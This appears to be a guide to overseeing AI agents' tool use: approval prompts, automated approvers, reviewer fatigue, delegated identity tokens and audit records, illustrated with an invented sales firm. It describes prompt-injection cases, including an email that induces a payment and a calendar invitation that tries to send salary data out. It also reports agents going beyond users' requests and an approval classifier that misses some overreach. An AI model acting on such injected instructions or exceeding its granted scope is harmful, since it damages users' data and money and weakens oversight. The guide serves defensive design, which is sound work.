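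Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click than an employee would. They also reviewed coding commands, which can look alarming when they are destructive, whereas a customer update with the wrong ID looks like any other update. The sessions from everyday use came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded them. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure how common harm is in ordinary use.

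### What independent studies found

In independent experiments, people caught more unsafe requests but still missed many. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description and 76% when they saw the most effective display.

Yan tested actions closer to those of workplace connectors. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants were divided into three groups:

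- People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
- In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People blocked 53.9% of the seven.
- People who set their own standing rules blocked about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive requests that came back to them.

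The first two results are too close to rank in a study of this size. In the group with the model, every excessive action reached a person, and people approved 46% of them. Asking a person to approve an action is therefore a much weaker safeguard than blocking it. Some users may have approved an action because they wanted what it offered, such as the lounge pass.

The difference from Anthropic's 13.6% is probably due largely to the test conditions. Participants in both independent experiments only had to review requests, made at most 18 decisions and often saw bad requests. Anthropic's testers were doing coding work and saw one dangerous prompt among many others. An employee with a job to finish is more like Anthropic's testers, while a dedicated reviewer with a short queue is more like the participants in the independent experiments. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main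 danger when violations are rare.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The most common type, at 36%, was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which includes connectors. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, so awareness training alone may not help much.

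*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had allowed all actions without prompts in 80 of these, and the prompt did not show what the command would do in 31. Some reports fall into both groups.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, participants almost always examined an action when the software explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. But supervising the agent narrowed their attention to the path it had chosen, which made them less aware of manipulative page designs.

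### Frequent approval, plan approval or automated approval

The best argument for frequent approval prompts is that the user has information that the software lacks. Only the salesperson knows which branch of the bakery called. To defend against prompt injection, Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the results of earlier calls, so the classifier's input would not show that `find_customer` had returned two branches. The counterargument is that people stop applying what they know after dozens of prompts, and an approval given by habit is weak evidence that anyone took responsibility. Many people also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

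Plan approval needs a person's attention once, at a point where people seem willing to give it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, the most common reason given. A person reading the plan can catch this before any damage occurs. The main objection, as with the bakery's two branches, is that the agent writes the plan before it knows which record it will change. Software can reduce this problem by turning the plan into limits. If the plan is to "update one customer and email that customer", the gateway should allow one update and one recipient, and request approval again before anything else. A person should still review the email before it is sent, because approving the step is different from approving the text.

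An automated approver can check every call without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Anthropic's auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files, without a check. A fast filter tuned to block too much screens the rest, and a slower, more careful check reviews whatever it blocks. In Anthropic's own tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions.

However, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

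A flaw in a shared classifier also affects every agent that depends on it, whereas a tired employee's lapse affects a single request. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, in tests by the outside firm Trajectory Labs. But only 0.09% of the attacks had succeeded against its latest models even without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of how well the approver itself works. The company says auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

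The evidence supports using a plan to set the limits of a task, an automated approver to check routine calls within those limits, and a person to approve or reject the few calls that could do lasting harm.

### Products that approve automatically by default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial, Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

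On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Enterprise administrators are due to get an email before the default changes for them. This change matters more for connectors than the August one, because many people who use agents for email and customer records never open a coding tool. The test results Anthropic published in August cover only Claude Code. A firm that has set a connector's tool to "Needs approval" should use a harmless test tool to check that the prompt still reaches a person.

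OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer. By default, the reviewer checks only requests that reach outside the project's workspace, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues. Hall writes on the news site 9to5Mac that OpenAI was for a time more cautious with its strongest GPT-5.6 model and chose not to use automatic approval for it.

### How much review people can do

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 approval prompts a day, or 25 for each of 400 employees. At 5 seconds per prompt, employees would spend a total of 13.9 hours a day on them. That is enough time to find the button on each prompt, but not to compare details such as two branches of a bakery. At 33 seconds per prompt, the time people took with the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the total would be 92 hours a day.

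If rules and an automated approver decide most requests and send 200 to a person, a reviewer can spend 2 minutes on each. That totals 6.7 hours, which is half the time the staff spent on clicking and less than one reviewer's working day. The reviewer has time to open the customer record or call the salesperson.

This only works if the selection is good, because a dangerous request outside the 200 never reaches a person. The company can check the selection by filling 20 of the 200 places with requests drawn at random from those that would otherwise have run without review. If the reviewer refuses any of them, the selection rules need changing.

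The automated approver's mistakes also take up time. If it handles 10,000 requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, that is 40 a day. The agent can often continue another way, but some of these requests will come back to a person. Past approvals of similar requests alone are not a good reason to require approval for fewer actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than what people want.

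### Testing a gate with planted requests

A company can measure how well its own gate works much as Anthropic did, by planting requests that a reviewer should refuse. At the invented firm, a planted request might ask to export all customer records to an outside address.

1. The security team writes requests that clearly break a rule, using invented customers and an address that the firm controls.
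2. It makes sure that approval has no effect. The gateway recognises a planted request by an identifier that the reviewer can't see, and never passes it to the connector.
3. It mixes the requests into normal work at random times, including late in the day and after long runs of harmless prompts.
4. It records how many the reviewers refuse, and how many ordinary requests they wrongly refuse over the same period.
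5. It tells reviewers immediately after each test, and uses the results to improve the prompts and the workload rather than to punish individuals.

Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Planted requests should stay rare, because reviewers who expect one every hour will be more alert than usual.

Reviewers can get a perfect score on a small test and still have a substantial miss rate. Suppose they catch all 30 planted requests. If their true miss rate were 10%, the chance of this would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. That is unlikely but possible, so the test can't rule out a miss rate close to 10%. The next table shows the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time.

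| Planted requests, all caught | Miss rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but thirty versions of the same export request mostly test whether reviewers recognise that request. Results for one kind of action don't carry over to another, so a gate for payments needs its own test. An automated approver can go through hundreds of varied requests in an afternoon, and the team should repeat that test whenever the vendor changes the underlying model. Human reviewers would notice 300 planted requests in a short period, so their test has to run over months, and the company may never be able to show that they miss fewer than one in a hundred.

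## Identifying the person and the agent behind each action

On 14 April, the customer database at the invented firm logs that the account `crm-connector` read the record of Harbour Street Bakery's Station Road branch. The entry correctly names the account that sent the request, but the whole sales team reaches the database through that account, so nobody can tell from the entry who wanted the record. If the agent had used a salesperson's own login, the entry would name the salesperson, even if the agent chose to read the record while she was at lunch.

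A database normally logs the account whose credentials came with the request. Whether that account identifies a person, an agent or neither depends on how the firm set up the credentials. If a name was never logged, nobody can recover it from the log later.

### One query under three arrangements

Suppose Maya Reid, a salesperson at the firm, asks her agent for the Station Road branch's record. The connector calls `read_customer` with `C-2291`, and the database adds a line to its log. The format below is illustrative.

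```
Shared service account
10:42:07  account=crm-connector  action=read  record=C-2291

Maya's own login
10:42:07  account=m.reid  action=read  record=C-2291

Separate agent identity, acting for Maya
10:42:07  account=m.reid  actor=sales-agent  action=read  record=C-2291
```

A service account belongs to a program, not a person. When everyone shares one, the database logs the same account name no matter who made the request. The account also needs access to every record any salesperson might need, so the database can't block Maya from seeing a colleague's customer records. The gateway may log her name, but the database's log can't confirm it.

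If the agent uses Maya's login, the database applies her permissions but logs the same line it would if she had opened the record herself. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this arrangement undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having done something. The agent can also reach everything Maya can. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* quotes a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

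With a separate identity, the agent can do only what both it and Maya are allowed to do. It cannot edit records if it has read-only access, even if Maya may edit them, and it cannot read regions outside Maya's own, even if it has access to every region. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this arrangement for tasks that an agent does for one person. If a database can log only one account per request, the gateway has to record the other, and both logs need the same request identifier.

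Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity software vendor. Only 28% of the organisations surveyed could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The other 72% may include firms that can trace actions in most of their systems, so the survey shows only that complete tracing is uncommon.

### Delegated access with OAuth

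OAuth 2.0 is the standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. MCP uses it as its main method of authorising agents. When Maya links her database account to the agent's application, the process usually runs like this:

1. The application sends Maya's browser to an authorization server, which handles sign-in and issues tokens. The request names the application and the scope it wants, here `customers.read`.
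2. Maya signs in on the server's own page, so the application never sees her password. The page lists the permissions, and she consents.
3. The server sends her browser back to the application with a short-lived code.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The connector sends the token with each request. The database checks that it trusts the issuer, that the token is meant for this database, that the scope covers the request and that the token has not expired.
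6. When the token expires, perhaps after an hour, the application can use a refresh token to get another one without asking Maya again.

Because of the last step, a short token lifetime doesn't mean that Maya consented recently. The token may identify the application as well as Maya, but one application can run several agents.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If someone steals Maya's token, the database logs the thief's requests under her name. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes the sender prove with each request that it holds a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the application request permissions more specific than a scope, such as reading only `C-2291`.

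### Two names in one token

Token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets an authorization server issue a token that names both the person represented and the party acting. The application sends the server Maya's token and the agent's own token. If the firm's policy allows this agent to act for Maya, the server returns a token whose contents might look like this:

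```json
{
  "iss": "firm-sign-in",
  "sub": "m.reid",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-agent" },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "iat": 1776163320,
  "exp": 1776163620
}
```

The `sub` field, short for subject, names Maya, and `act`, short for actor, names the agent. `aud` is the service that should accept the token. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts five minutes. The server signs the token, so nobody can change a name without invalidating the signature.

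RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Maya, not the agent. A vendor can therefore support token exchange without identifying the agent. A buyer should ask for a sample token and the database log entry it produced.

Suppose `sales-agent` hands the lookup to a second agent, `lookup-agent`. If it simply passed on its own token, the database would log the wrong agent. Thakker adds that forwarding a token gives thieves another place to steal it at every step. Instead, the second agent should get a new token through another exchange:

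```json
{
  "iss": "firm-sign-in",
  "sub": "m.reid",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "sales-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "iat": 1776163330,
  "exp": 1776163450
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the call, and the inner one names the agent that passed it the task. Under RFC 8693, the database must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow the call, but it can still log them for investigators.

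These names are only as reliable as the server's check of each agent. If ten agents share one credential, `act` can't distinguish between them. Some newer proposals have each participant sign its own part of the chain. One of them, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol described by Surapani and colleagues, records the person's authorisation and adds a signed entry each time an agent delegates. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the chain offline.

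### Authority along the chain

Surapani and colleagues sort the parties to a tool call into five levels. The right-hand column applies them to Maya's request, with invented limits.

| Level | At the firm | Authority for this request |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maya | Read and edit customers in her region |
| Operator | The firm, which chooses the tools and sets the policy | Let agents read customer records but not edit them |
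| Main agent | `sales-agent` | Read customers in Maya's region for this task |
| Sub-agent | `lookup-agent` | Read `C-2291` for two minutes |
| Tool | `read_customer` on the database | Return that one record |

Authority may shrink from one level to the next but must not grow. Maya can't give the agent permission to edit, because the firm forbids it, and the firm's policy can't give the agent access to regions that Maya isn't allowed to see. The levels describe an order of authority, but tasks don't have to follow a fixed route through them, since a main agent may split a task among several sub-agents or use none.

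Information about the task often gets lost between the user's request and the tool call. A main agent may give a sub-agent a summary that omits the user's limits, and the sub-agent may then call the tool with a credential that identifies only the program. The call passes every credential check, but nobody can trace it to a person's request.

RFC 8693 leaves the scope of the new token to the authorization server's policy, so it doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks. The firm has to configure the server to refuse any scope wider than that of Maya's token. Macaroons, another kind of token, enforce this rule by design, because a holder can add restrictions before passing one on but can't remove any.

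### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no permission to write to the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

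Surapani and colleagues describe a version with agents, in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. Even if the log correctly named the user and both agents, it would not show that the instruction came from whoever wrote the email.

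A token limited to reading would have stopped the payment. Surapani and colleagues also propose requiring fresh authorisation before an agent that has read untrusted material writes anything in the same session. Thakker warns that a gateway that attaches credentials to any request an agent makes is itself a confused deputy, and recommends a separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions and a list of allowed destinations.

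### Binding an approval to one action

Even a token that names Maya doesn't show that she approved a particular call. A logged click on "Approve" shows only that someone or something used her open session, and that might have been an agent controlling her browser.

For actions that could do lasting harm, the gateway can ask for a passkey. This is a pair of cryptographic keys, whose private key Maya unlocks with a PIN or a fingerprint. The gateway's comparison of two hashes already catches inputs that change after an approval, and the passkey adds evidence of who approved them. For the change to the bakery's phone number, it works like this:

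1. Before computing the first hash, the gateway adds the agent's name, an expiry time and a random number to the request. Because of the random number, two identical requests get different hashes.
2. The gateway shows Maya the request in readable form and asks her to use her passkey.
3. Her device signs a challenge that contains the hash. The gateway checks the signature against the public key registered to her.
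4. When the gateway compares the hashes, it also checks the expiry time. It marks the approval as used in the same step, so that two copies of the call can't both get through.

An auditor who doesn't trust the gateway's own entries can later use the signature to check that Maya's key approved this exact request. An ordinary sign-in doesn't provide this evidence. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the technology chief of iProov, which sells identity checks, raised the problem at a 2026 conference of agents that can show a valid passkey sign-in when nobody has verified the specific intent.

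A passkey prompt usually shows the website's name but not the request, so a compromised gateway could display one phone number and have Maya sign the hash of another. For large payments, a separate app on her phone could show the details. A signature also can't show that she read the request, and NIST warns that habitual approval weakens the evidence.

The passkey prompt must appear on the firm's own sign-in page and never in the conversation with the agent. NIST notes that the MCP feature for requesting more input from a user could collect credentials, which the agent could then use to impersonate the user. The MCP specification warns against using it to request sensitive information.

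An approval can also become outdated before it expires. If Maya changes her instructions or the task ends, the gateway should cancel any approvals the agent has not yet used.

### Scheduled agents and staff who leave

Suppose the sales manager wants a list every morning of customers without a phone number, and the data owner agrees. An agent checks all 1,900 records at 2 a.m. every night. The quickest way to set this up is to store Maya's refresh token, but the database would then log the agent's reads as Maya's.

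This job serves the business rather than one person, so by Thakker's rule the agent should run entirely as itself. He gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets, which can read the queue but can change only labels and where each ticket goes. The nightly agent's token would have `sales-list-agent` as its subject and no `act` field. The record of who approved the schedule would name a person, as would the firm's register of agents, which needs an owner for each agent. The owner is responsible for the job, but the log shouldn't show the owner as having made each call.

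When nobody is there to sign in, the program has to prove its own identity. SPIFFE, an open framework for this purpose, gives a running program a short-lived credential after checking what the program is and where it runs. Surapani and colleagues recommend using this credential only to identify the program and having a separate system grant permission for each call.

If Maya leaves on 30 June and the firm closes her account, she can no longer sign in. But a refresh token issued by an outside service may still work, and agents she created may keep running. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, lists such orphaned identities and dormant credentials among the risks of AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The firm may not know which agents to look for. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai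 of the security company Sequretek says developers can create, change and delete agents inside an application without involving the firm's central identity system.

On Maya's last day, an administrator should:

- give each of her agents a new owner who accepts the role, or suspend the agent
- revoke her tokens at every outside service, then check that a test call fails
- cancel unused approvals and schedules that run under her name
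- keep `m.reid` in old records and never assign it to anyone else.

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that a firm can end an agent's access without deleting its history. Firms also need to check an agent's access when the person it acts for changes jobs. If Maya moves to the finance department, an agent that acts with her permissions may become able to read payment data.

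### NIST's project and the state of the standards

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for public comments on a possible project about agent identity. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to bind it to a human's identity when a person has to authorise an action. It also asks how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone. On non-repudiation, it asks how to trace agent actions back to human authorisation, and how to make agents keep verifiable logs of their actions and intent.

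The August post reports that people commonly give agents their own personal and work credentials. NIST calls sharing credentials "a bad idea in all contexts" and says it leaves gaps in accountability, particularly in finance and health care. NIST says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry but gives no figures for how common credential sharing is.

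The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors followed it with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which sets out the ten principles. Biometric Update reports that under these principles, each agent has its own identity, can be traced to whoever launched it, and has minimal access that can be revoked. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten.

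The project is still at an early stage. In mid-November, its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" and the project description as still to come. (US federal agencies now have to use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples, but a firm can't yet cite either as a finished standard.

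Many of the building blocks are already final, though. The table covers those most relevant to identifying people and agents.

| Standard or proposal | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access without sharing a password | Final since 2012 |
| SCIM | Creating and removing accounts across systems | Final since 2015 |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Naming the person and the agent in one token | Final since 2020 |
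| Rich Authorization Requests | Permissions more specific than a scope | Final since 2023 |
| DPoP | Making a stolen token useless without its key | Final since 2023 |
| NIST's token guidelines | Protecting tokens from theft and misuse | Final since September 2026 |
| OAuth 2.1, which MCP follows | Updating OAuth 2.0 | Draft in February 2026 |
| WIMSE | Identifying programs across several systems | Emerging in August 2026 |
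| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Using a firm's sign-in system to obtain access to other services | Emerging in August 2026 |
| FIDO's work on agents | Agent credentials bound to a user's identity | Early work in August 2026 |
| *Agent Identity Registry* | Registering agents with competing registrars | Internet-Draft of May 2026 |

The August post calls the token guidelines a draft because NIST (2026) didn't publish the final version until 15 September. An Internet-Draft such as *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) carries much less weight than a standard. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it.

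A firm can therefore already use finalized standards to identify both Maya and her agent in one token, but it is harder to express what she asked the agent to do. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for stating a task's purpose in a form that outside services could enforce. So if a firm wants an outside database to accept "look up this one customer for a sales call" as a limit, it has to agree with the vendor on how to write it.

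## What the approval and action records should contain

On 12 May, an agent at the invented firm calls `export_customers` and receives a file with all 1,900 customer records. The data owner, who had agreed only to lookups of one customer at a time, finds out the next morning and wants to know:

- Who asked for this, and in what words?
- Who or what approved it?
- What exactly did the approval cover?
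- What did the approver see before deciding?
- Which policy applied?
- How long was the approval valid?
- What did the agent then do?
- What changed as a result?

To answer all of these questions, the data owner needs the approval record, the action record, and a way to get from one to the other.

### Fields of the approval record

One format can serve install approvals, account links, plan approvals and action approvals, as long as a field states which kind it is.

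| Field | What it holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ID and time | A unique ID and the time of the decision | Action records refer to the ID, and the time shows whether approval came before the action |
| Kind | Install, account link, plan or action | "Approved" can mean any of the four |
| Decision | Approved, refused, expired, waived or withdrawn | A reader must be able to find decisions that stopped something |
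| Requester | The person's account and role | Shows whether someone approved their own request |
| Approver and role | The account, and the role it held that day | People change jobs, and the approver's right to decide depends on the role at the time |
| Human or automated | Person, rule or model, with the version of a rule or model | A rule applies to every case alike, while a person may have weighed this one |
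| Connector version and tool fingerprint | The version, the list of tools and its hash | The vendor can add or change tools under the same name |
| Scopes and users | The permissions granted, and to which team | Shows whether a later token carried more, or someone else used it |
| Stated purpose | The task that justified the request | A reader can compare later use with it |
| Evidence reviewed | Tool list, test output, or the exact prompt on the screen | Shows what the approver could have known |
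| Conditions | Limits on use, as numbers or lists where possible | Software can check a number but not a sentence |
| Expiry | The date or event that ends the approval | Shows whether the approval was still in force |

Software often doesn't record what the approver saw. If Maya Reid approves the change to the bakery's phone number and the log holds only "approved, C-2291", nobody can later tell whether her prompt mentioned the other branch. The gateway should therefore store either the text of the prompt as she saw it or the values and template version that produced it.

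### Fields of the action record

| Field | What it holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IDs and time | An ID for the call, an ID for the task, and the time | One task may produce dozens of calls |
| Agent and model version | The agent's identity and settings, and the model's exact version | The same agent can behave differently after an update |
| Person represented | The user, and any agents in between | Connects the call to someone's authority |
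| Original request | The user's words, or a pointer to them | Shows how far the call went beyond the request |
| Tool | The connector, the tool and the current fingerprint | A reader can compare them with the approval |
| Inputs | The values that the gateway actually sent | These decide which record changes |
| Policy decision | Allow, ask or block, with the rule and its version | Explains why the call went through |
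| Link to the approval | The ID of the install approval and of any action approval | An empty field shows that nobody approved this call |
| Result | What the connector returned, including errors | Separates attempts from completed actions |
| Change | Old and new values, or the number of records and their destination | A success code doesn't show what is different now |

Tool inputs need careful recording because software can change them between the decision and the call. According to Anthropic's documentation on monitoring Claude Code, the permission step can rewrite a tool's inputs, so the values logged with the decision may differ from those logged with the result. If they differ, an investigator who reads only the decision record would attribute the wrong values to the agent.

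The result and the change are also easy to confuse. If the agent updates the wrong branch of the bakery, the database still returns "success". Only the old and new values under `C-1146` show which customer's correct number the agent overwrote.

### The records of 3 March and 12 May

The firm's software checked only the connector's name, so the export tool got through. Suppose the reviewer nevertheless wrote a full record of the approval on 3 March. The fingerprints are shortened here.

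```json
{
  "record_id": "APR-0303-01",
  "time": "2026-03-03T14:20:00Z",
  "kind": "install",
  "decision": "approved",
  "requester": "j.ward, sales manager",
  "approver": "k.osei, IT security reviewer",
  "decided_by": "person",
  "connector": "customer-database",
  "connector_version": "unnumbered, hosted by vendor",
  "tools": ["find_customer", "read_customer"],
  "tool_fingerprint": "5e0c...91d7",
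  "scopes": ["customers.read"],
  "users": "sales-team",
  "purpose": "Look up contact details during customer calls",
  "evidence": ["tool list of 3 March", "data owner's agreement"],
  "conditions": { "max_records_per_call": 1 },
  "expires": "2026-09-03"
}
```

By 12 May, the firm has given its agents their own identities. Owen Pike, who prepares reports for the sales team and may read customers in every region, asks the agent which customers have no email address. The gateway writes this record:

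```json
{
  "record_id": "ACT-88213",
  "time": "2026-05-12T09:17:26Z",
  "task_id": "TSK-5521",
  "agent": "sales-agent, settings version 14",
  "model": "example-model-2026-04",
  "on_behalf_of": "o.pike",
  "request": "Which of our customers have no email address?",
  "connector": "customer-database",
  "tool": "export_customers",
  "tool_fingerprint": "b83f...2a60",
  "scope_used": "customers.read",
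  "inputs": { "filter": "all" },
  "policy_decision": "allow",
  "decided_by": "rule",
  "policy_rule": "reads-through-approved-connectors, version 6",
  "install_approval": "APR-0303-01",
  "action_approval": null,
  "result": "success",
  "change": { "records_returned": 1900, "sent_to": "agent workspace" }
}
```

The `tool` field shows that the call was outside the approval, because `export_customers` is not among the `tools` the reviewer approved. Checking the scope or the expiry time would not catch this, since an export uses the same permission as a lookup and the approval had not expired. The record count, 1,900, also exceeds the limit of one per call.

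The fingerprints differ too, so the vendor must have changed the tool list after 3 March. That alone doesn't put this call outside the approval, because every harmless `find_customer` call after 20 April also carries the new fingerprint. But if the vendor had changed `read_customer` to accept a list of customers, the tool name would still match the approval, and the firm would need the fingerprint to detect the change. The firm could also store a fingerprint for each tool to see which one had changed.

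The empty `action_approval` field shows that nobody approved the export itself, and `policy_rule` records why the gateway didn't require approval. Owen typed an ordinary question and never saw an approval prompt. A nightly query for calls to tools not listed in the linked approval would have found the export within a day.

### Refusals, timeouts, waivers and withdrawals

A log of completed calls leaves out every call that a gate blocked. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent requests the salary record, then tries to send an email. The software blocks both calls because the task covers only reading the calendar and because an untrusted document prompted them.

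The log should include refused calls as well as completed ones. If a calendar invitation leads an agent to attempt a theft, a log of completed calls would show only that the agent read the calendar. Adding the refused calls shows the attempted theft and the invitation that started it, so the user can confirm the block, allow the call once or narrow the agent's permissions. Surapani and colleagues argue that a firm can't tell correct refusals from mistaken ones if it can't explain them, and that users need the log to contest refusals.

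Other decisions belong in the log for similar reasons:

- **Timeouts.** Expired requests can reveal gaps in cover. If a manager finds 40 expired prompts from Saturdays, the firm probably needs a weekend deputy.
- **Waivers.** A waiver lets someone depart from a rule for a limited time or purpose. Suppose the head of security lets the sales team use a high-risk connector for 14 days before its test is complete. Without a waiver record, an auditor can't distinguish this from an approver who forgot the test. The record should name the rule, the reason, the end date and any extra precaution.
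- **Policy changes.** The export of 12 May refers to version 6 of a rule. If the firm corrects the rule on 20 May and keeps only the new text, nobody can check why the gateway allowed the call. The log needs the old and new text, the time and the person who made the change.
- **Withdrawals.** Two times matter here, that of the decision and that at which access actually stopped. A call between them points to a delay in the software, while a call after both points to a token that still works.

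When a user changes Claude Code's policy by switching permission modes, for example to the one that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code logs the old mode, the new mode and usually what triggered the switch. An investigator who finds 50 calls that ran without an approval prompt can then check whether the user had turned prompts off.

Collecting refusals may require more than one type of log entry. In Claude Code, a rejected call produces a decision entry but no result entry. For connectors that users configure themselves, the decision entry shows only the generic name `mcp_tool` unless someone turns on detailed logging. If Owen refused an export through one of these connectors under the default settings, the log would show that he rejected a call but wouldn't identify it as the export.

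### Automated decisions under a person's name

The log must never record an automated approval as a person's decision. Otherwise, an employee may have to answer for an approval they never gave, and the firm may believe that people reviewed far more calls than they did.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code records a `source` for each permission decision. The value `user_permanent` means that the user chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule. In an interactive terminal session, later calls that match the rule have the source `config`, which means that Claude Code decided without asking. But in sessions that another program runs, later matching calls keep the value `user_permanent`. If Owen chose that option once in such a session and the agent then made 299 matching lookups, the log would attribute 300 decisions to him, although he made only one.

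Log entries can also wrongly suggest that a user did something. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some technical failures of the permission prompt as `user_reject`, as if the user had clicked "No". Before version 2.1.246, it could log plugins (packages of additions that may include connectors) as `user-install` when an administrator had installed them for the whole organisation. A `user_prompt` entry doesn't prove that anyone typed something, because Claude Code also logs one for turns that it starts itself.

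The value `config` is accurate but vague. It can refer to the firm's policy, the user's own settings, the current permission mode, permission granted earlier in the session, or a tool that Claude Code treats as safe. The entry doesn't show which applied, so a reader can't tell, for example, whether the decision came from a policy an administrator wrote or from settings the user chose.

Anthropic's monitoring page for Cowork, which runs agent tasks in Anthropic's desktop app, lists four verdicts from the automated approver: `allow`, `block`, `no_verdict` and `unavailable`. Cowork denies the call in the last two cases as well, but logging them separately from `block` distinguishes most technical failures from real objections. A check that fails partway through can still end as `block`.

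When a person creates a standing rule, a firm that builds its own log should write one approval record naming that person. It should then link each later call under the rule to that rule and set `decided_by` to `rule`. If a model recommends approval and a person confirms it, the log should record the recommendation and the confirmation as separate entries, so that a reader can see how often the person departs from the model's recommendations.

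### Approvals as events, or as part of a tool call

The framework of Ojewale and colleagues gives human decisions the same standing in the log as technical events. It has three types of decision event:

- An `Approval` authorises something, such as using a dataset or putting a model into service.
- A `RiskWaiver` allows a departure from a standard control, within limits of time or scope.
- An `Attestation` is a statement that someone vouches for, such as that a licence permits a particular use.

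Each event holds the decision's owner, the rationale, identifiers for what the decision covers, any constraints, and references to evidence such as a risk assessment. A waiver can therefore be recorded as its own event instead of in the comments of an approval. For a connector, the vendor's statement that it deletes records after 30 days would be an attestation, and the reviewer's acceptance of that statement would be an approval.

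All events also share these core fields: an ID, a time, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form `details` field, and values that help a reader detect changes. An organisation can add a profile with stricter requirements. In one of the paper's examples, the profile requires an approval before any high-risk model goes into service. A similar profile for connectors could require an approval naming the tool before any call to it, which would have exposed the export of 12 May.

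Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source program that prompts an approver for these details on the command line and writes them to the same file as the technical events. A settings file determines which answers are required. The program is a proof of concept. They leave for future research how auditors use such records and whether the records change anyone's behaviour.

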